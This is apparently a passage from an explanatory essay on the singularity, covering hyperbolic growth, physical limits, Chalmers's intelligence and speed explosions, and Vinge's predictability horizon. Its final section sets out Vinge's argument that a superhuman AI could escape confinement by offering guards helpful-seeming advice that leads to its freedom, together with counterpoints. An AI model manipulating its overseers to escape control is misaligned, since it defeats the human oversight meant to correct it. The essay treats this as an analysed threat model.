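Energy use growing by 2.3% a year would take about 400 years to reach the third limit, whereas the hyperbola reaches it only ten weeks before the blow-up date. The last row is absurd, since sunlight takes eight minutes to reach the Earth. Limits on speed would stop growth from following the curve well before then.

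The economy can therefore follow the curve to many times its present size even if the curve fails years before t*. Karnofsky reads the infinity in Roodman's model this way, suggesting that it could mean "the fastest growth possible before we hit the limits". On that reading, growth can be dramatic even if the second premise isn't literally true, but t* is no longer a special date in the real world.

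The limits also allow some forecasts about the distant future. Ord notes that growth beyond the solar system would be slow and cubic. If a civilization spread at the speed of light through evenly scattered stars, the volume it reached would grow as t³, where t is the time since it set out. Its growth rate would be 3/t, or 2% a year after 150 years and 0.3% after 1,000. This corresponds to b = −1/3 in the growth equation.

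It may therefore be safer to forecast slow growth in the year 10,000 than to forecast the growth rate in 2050. The period just before the limits take effect is the hardest to predict, partly because small errors in a hyperbola's growth rate become huge errors in its level near t*. But slow growth after that period is still foreseeable, so the period is not a horizon beyond which nothing can be predicted.

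### A singularity without a horizon

A quantity can go to infinity without anything important happening. Imagine a city of a million people with 1,000 payphones, which removes 100 of them every year. The number of people per payphone is

10,000/(10 − t)

where t is the time in years. This is a perfect hyperbola with b = 1. The ratio starts at 1,000, doubles in five years, reaches 10,000 after nine and becomes infinite after ten. On that day a worker removes the last payphone, and the city's residents can foresee the following week as well as they could foresee any other.

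Ord's example of a machine that reaches perfect reliability works the same way. A graph of research output per human researcher would too, if AI took over the work and the last human left. That would matter far more than the end of payphones, but the infinity would still come from dividing by zero and wouldn't show that research had become infinitely fast.

The third premise therefore has to be defended separately for each measure. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) considers a case where one ability, such as programming, improves itself because better programmers create still better programmers. People also care about other abilities, such as doing science, making peace or being happy. Chalmers explains that an explosion in programming ability brings an explosion in one of these only if a large enough gain in programming can always produce a further gain in that ability.

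Chalmers finds this more plausible for science than for happiness. He adds that skilled programmers wouldn't have to be happy themselves if they could create systems that were. He suspects that enough abilities are linked to make an explosion interesting, but considers the strength of the links an open question. Software efficiency, the quantity in many models of AI takeoff, is much more likely to matter than the number of people per payphone. But an efficient AI system could still be poor at many kinds of work.

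### A horizon without a singularity

The best-known case for the fourth premise comes from Vinge, and it doesn't depend on a growth curve. He points out that people can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argues that minds able to run such tests much faster than people can would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only more technology than society would ever properly absorb.

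Vernor Vinge used a growth curve mainly to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive. Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and on that basis he wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. If hardware progress levelled off first, he thought the result might look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress.

Suppose that AI ability, on some agreed scale, starts at a thousandth of the human level and doubles every two years. It passes the human level after about 20 years and reaches a thousand times that level after about 40. The doubling time never changes, and there is no t*. But if Vinge is right, there is a horizon around year 20. This horizon is a threshold date, so its timing depends on where human ability lies on the scale. Linear growth in ability would also produce such a horizon, but at a different time.

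Vinge's argument therefore doesn't show that a growth curve implies a horizon. If his argument is right, the horizon comes when machines surpass human minds, which could happen long before a blow-up or without one.

### Intelligence and speed

Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion that Good described from a speed explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a faster one, as in Solomonoff's example. He argues that either could happen without the other, though discussions of the singularity often conflate them.

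The table extends his example. Each generation needs two years of its own thinking time to design the next, and the first generation thinks at human speed.

| Each new generation is | Speed after four years | Intelligence after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more intelligent but no faster | unchanged | 21% higher |
| Twice as fast but no more intelligent | infinite | unchanged |
| Twice as fast and 10% more intelligent | infinite | infinite |
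| Twice as fast, with intelligence gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on | infinite | 21% higher |

The third row is Chalmers's own case. He doesn't expect it to happen literally, because physical laws limit both speed and intelligence, but he thinks machines might approach those limits.

In the first row, intelligence grows exponentially and reaches ten times its starting level after about 48 years, which is another way to reach Vinge's horizon without a blow-up. The second row has a blow-up, but the minds in it don't get better. Vinge calls a mind that is only faster "weak superhumanity", and he doubts that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years. A human-level mind running at enormous speed could still transform research, but Vinge's comparison between humans and animals wouldn't apply to it directly.

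The blow-up in speed also depends on whose clock one uses. Each generation takes two years by the machines' own clock, so their speed grows exponentially, doubling every two years, and they never reach a final date. People outside see the same process as hyperbolic. Genewein and colleagues suggest that digital minds in this position might notice only that the physical world was slowing down enormously.

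Chalmers's argument for superintelligence doesn't depend on rapid progress. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for AI to reach human level, decades more to surpass every human, and further decades to become superintelligent. His argument does require that gains in intelligence keep producing proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent machines. Diminishing returns, as in the last row, could stop the process even if the machines became infinitely fast.

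### What forecasters could still predict

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version of Vinge's claim, absolute unpredictability, with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. A person would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move.

A chess beginner can't predict Deep Blue's moves but can predict that it will beat them, and the stronger the machine is, the safer this prediction becomes. People can lose the ability to foresee the steps and still foresee the result, at least when they know the machine's goal.

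Physics gives some predictions of this kind. Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any superintelligence, such as the speed of light and the energy that computation requires. Experiments on living things would take time unless a machine could simulate them accurately enough. A superintelligence also couldn't play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search far too many positions.

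These predictions are reliable but often not very useful. A machine can play superb chess without playing perfectly, and good approximations may get around many other limits. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can yet tell whether a superintelligence could cure all kinds of diseases or unlock fusion power. For many problems, we may only be able to learn how good an approximate solution can be by finding it and trying it.

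Economics offers predictions about groups of minds. If several superhuman agents want the same limited energy and materials, they will have to trade, share or fight over them, however clever they are. Vinge himself uses a form of this reasoning when he argues that automation is so advantageous that a ban would only let someone else develop it first. He also predicts that superhuman minds will exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows.

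Other writers have questioned how opaque Vinge's wall is. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. In the same year, Hanson used past economic transitions to estimate how fast the economy might grow after the next one. His estimate is weakly supported, but it is a meaningful forecast about a world that would be unpredictable if Vinge's strong claim were true. Economic reasoning could still fail if a single agent controlled everything, because that agent would have no rivals or trading partners to constrain it.

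We could learn more from the machines' goals than from physics or economics. Chalmers writes that in a world with superintelligence, the superintelligence's values may largely determine what happens. If people build AI systems that value scientific progress, and those systems build successors with the same values, we can expect much scientific progress without knowing what the discoveries will be.

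This reply works only if we know the goals and they stay the same. Chalmers himself allows that advanced AI might be so foreign that talk of goals and desires would not be useful. Vinge gives a reason to expect goals to change. He says a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he wonders what fellow-feeling it could have with the mind it used to be. Goals are therefore a good guide to the future only if people can shape them reliably and later systems preserve them.

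The fourth premise is too strong, since physics would still rule out some futures and known goals would make others likely. A weaker claim, that people would be unable to foresee many of the inventions and decisions of superhuman minds, is much more plausible. Some things would then be easier to forecast than others. Total energy use, for example, might remain predictable within broad limits long after people could no longer predict the design of the next machine.

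### The point of no return

Vinge also describes the singularity as a runaway "beyond any hope of control", which is a claim about power more than foresight. He doubts people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have years of thinking time to devise helpful advice that would also lead to its freedom. He thinks strict built-in rules would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous machines.

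This argument doesn't need a blow-up either. A machine that was a million times faster than people and never got any faster would have the same advantage over its guards. The argument isn't conclusive, because people might refuse to act on the advice, or build machines that didn't want to escape. Vinge compares the singularity to an avalanche, which small events can trigger, and says people still have the freedom to set its initial conditions.

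Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is a lack of motivation or a deliberate decision to prevent it. People might choose not to build such machines, or the machines might decide that creating successors was against their own interests. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government wouldn't try to stop the technology, because a foreign power might then get it first.

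The order in which AI systems arrive could also matter. Chalmers thinks an explosion might be inevitable if the first system to surpass humans strongly valued creating still more intelligent ones. If other systems came first, they might be able to keep the explosion under control. So the point of no return could be the day someone switched on a particular machine, whether AI progress at the time was hyperbolic, exponential or very slow.
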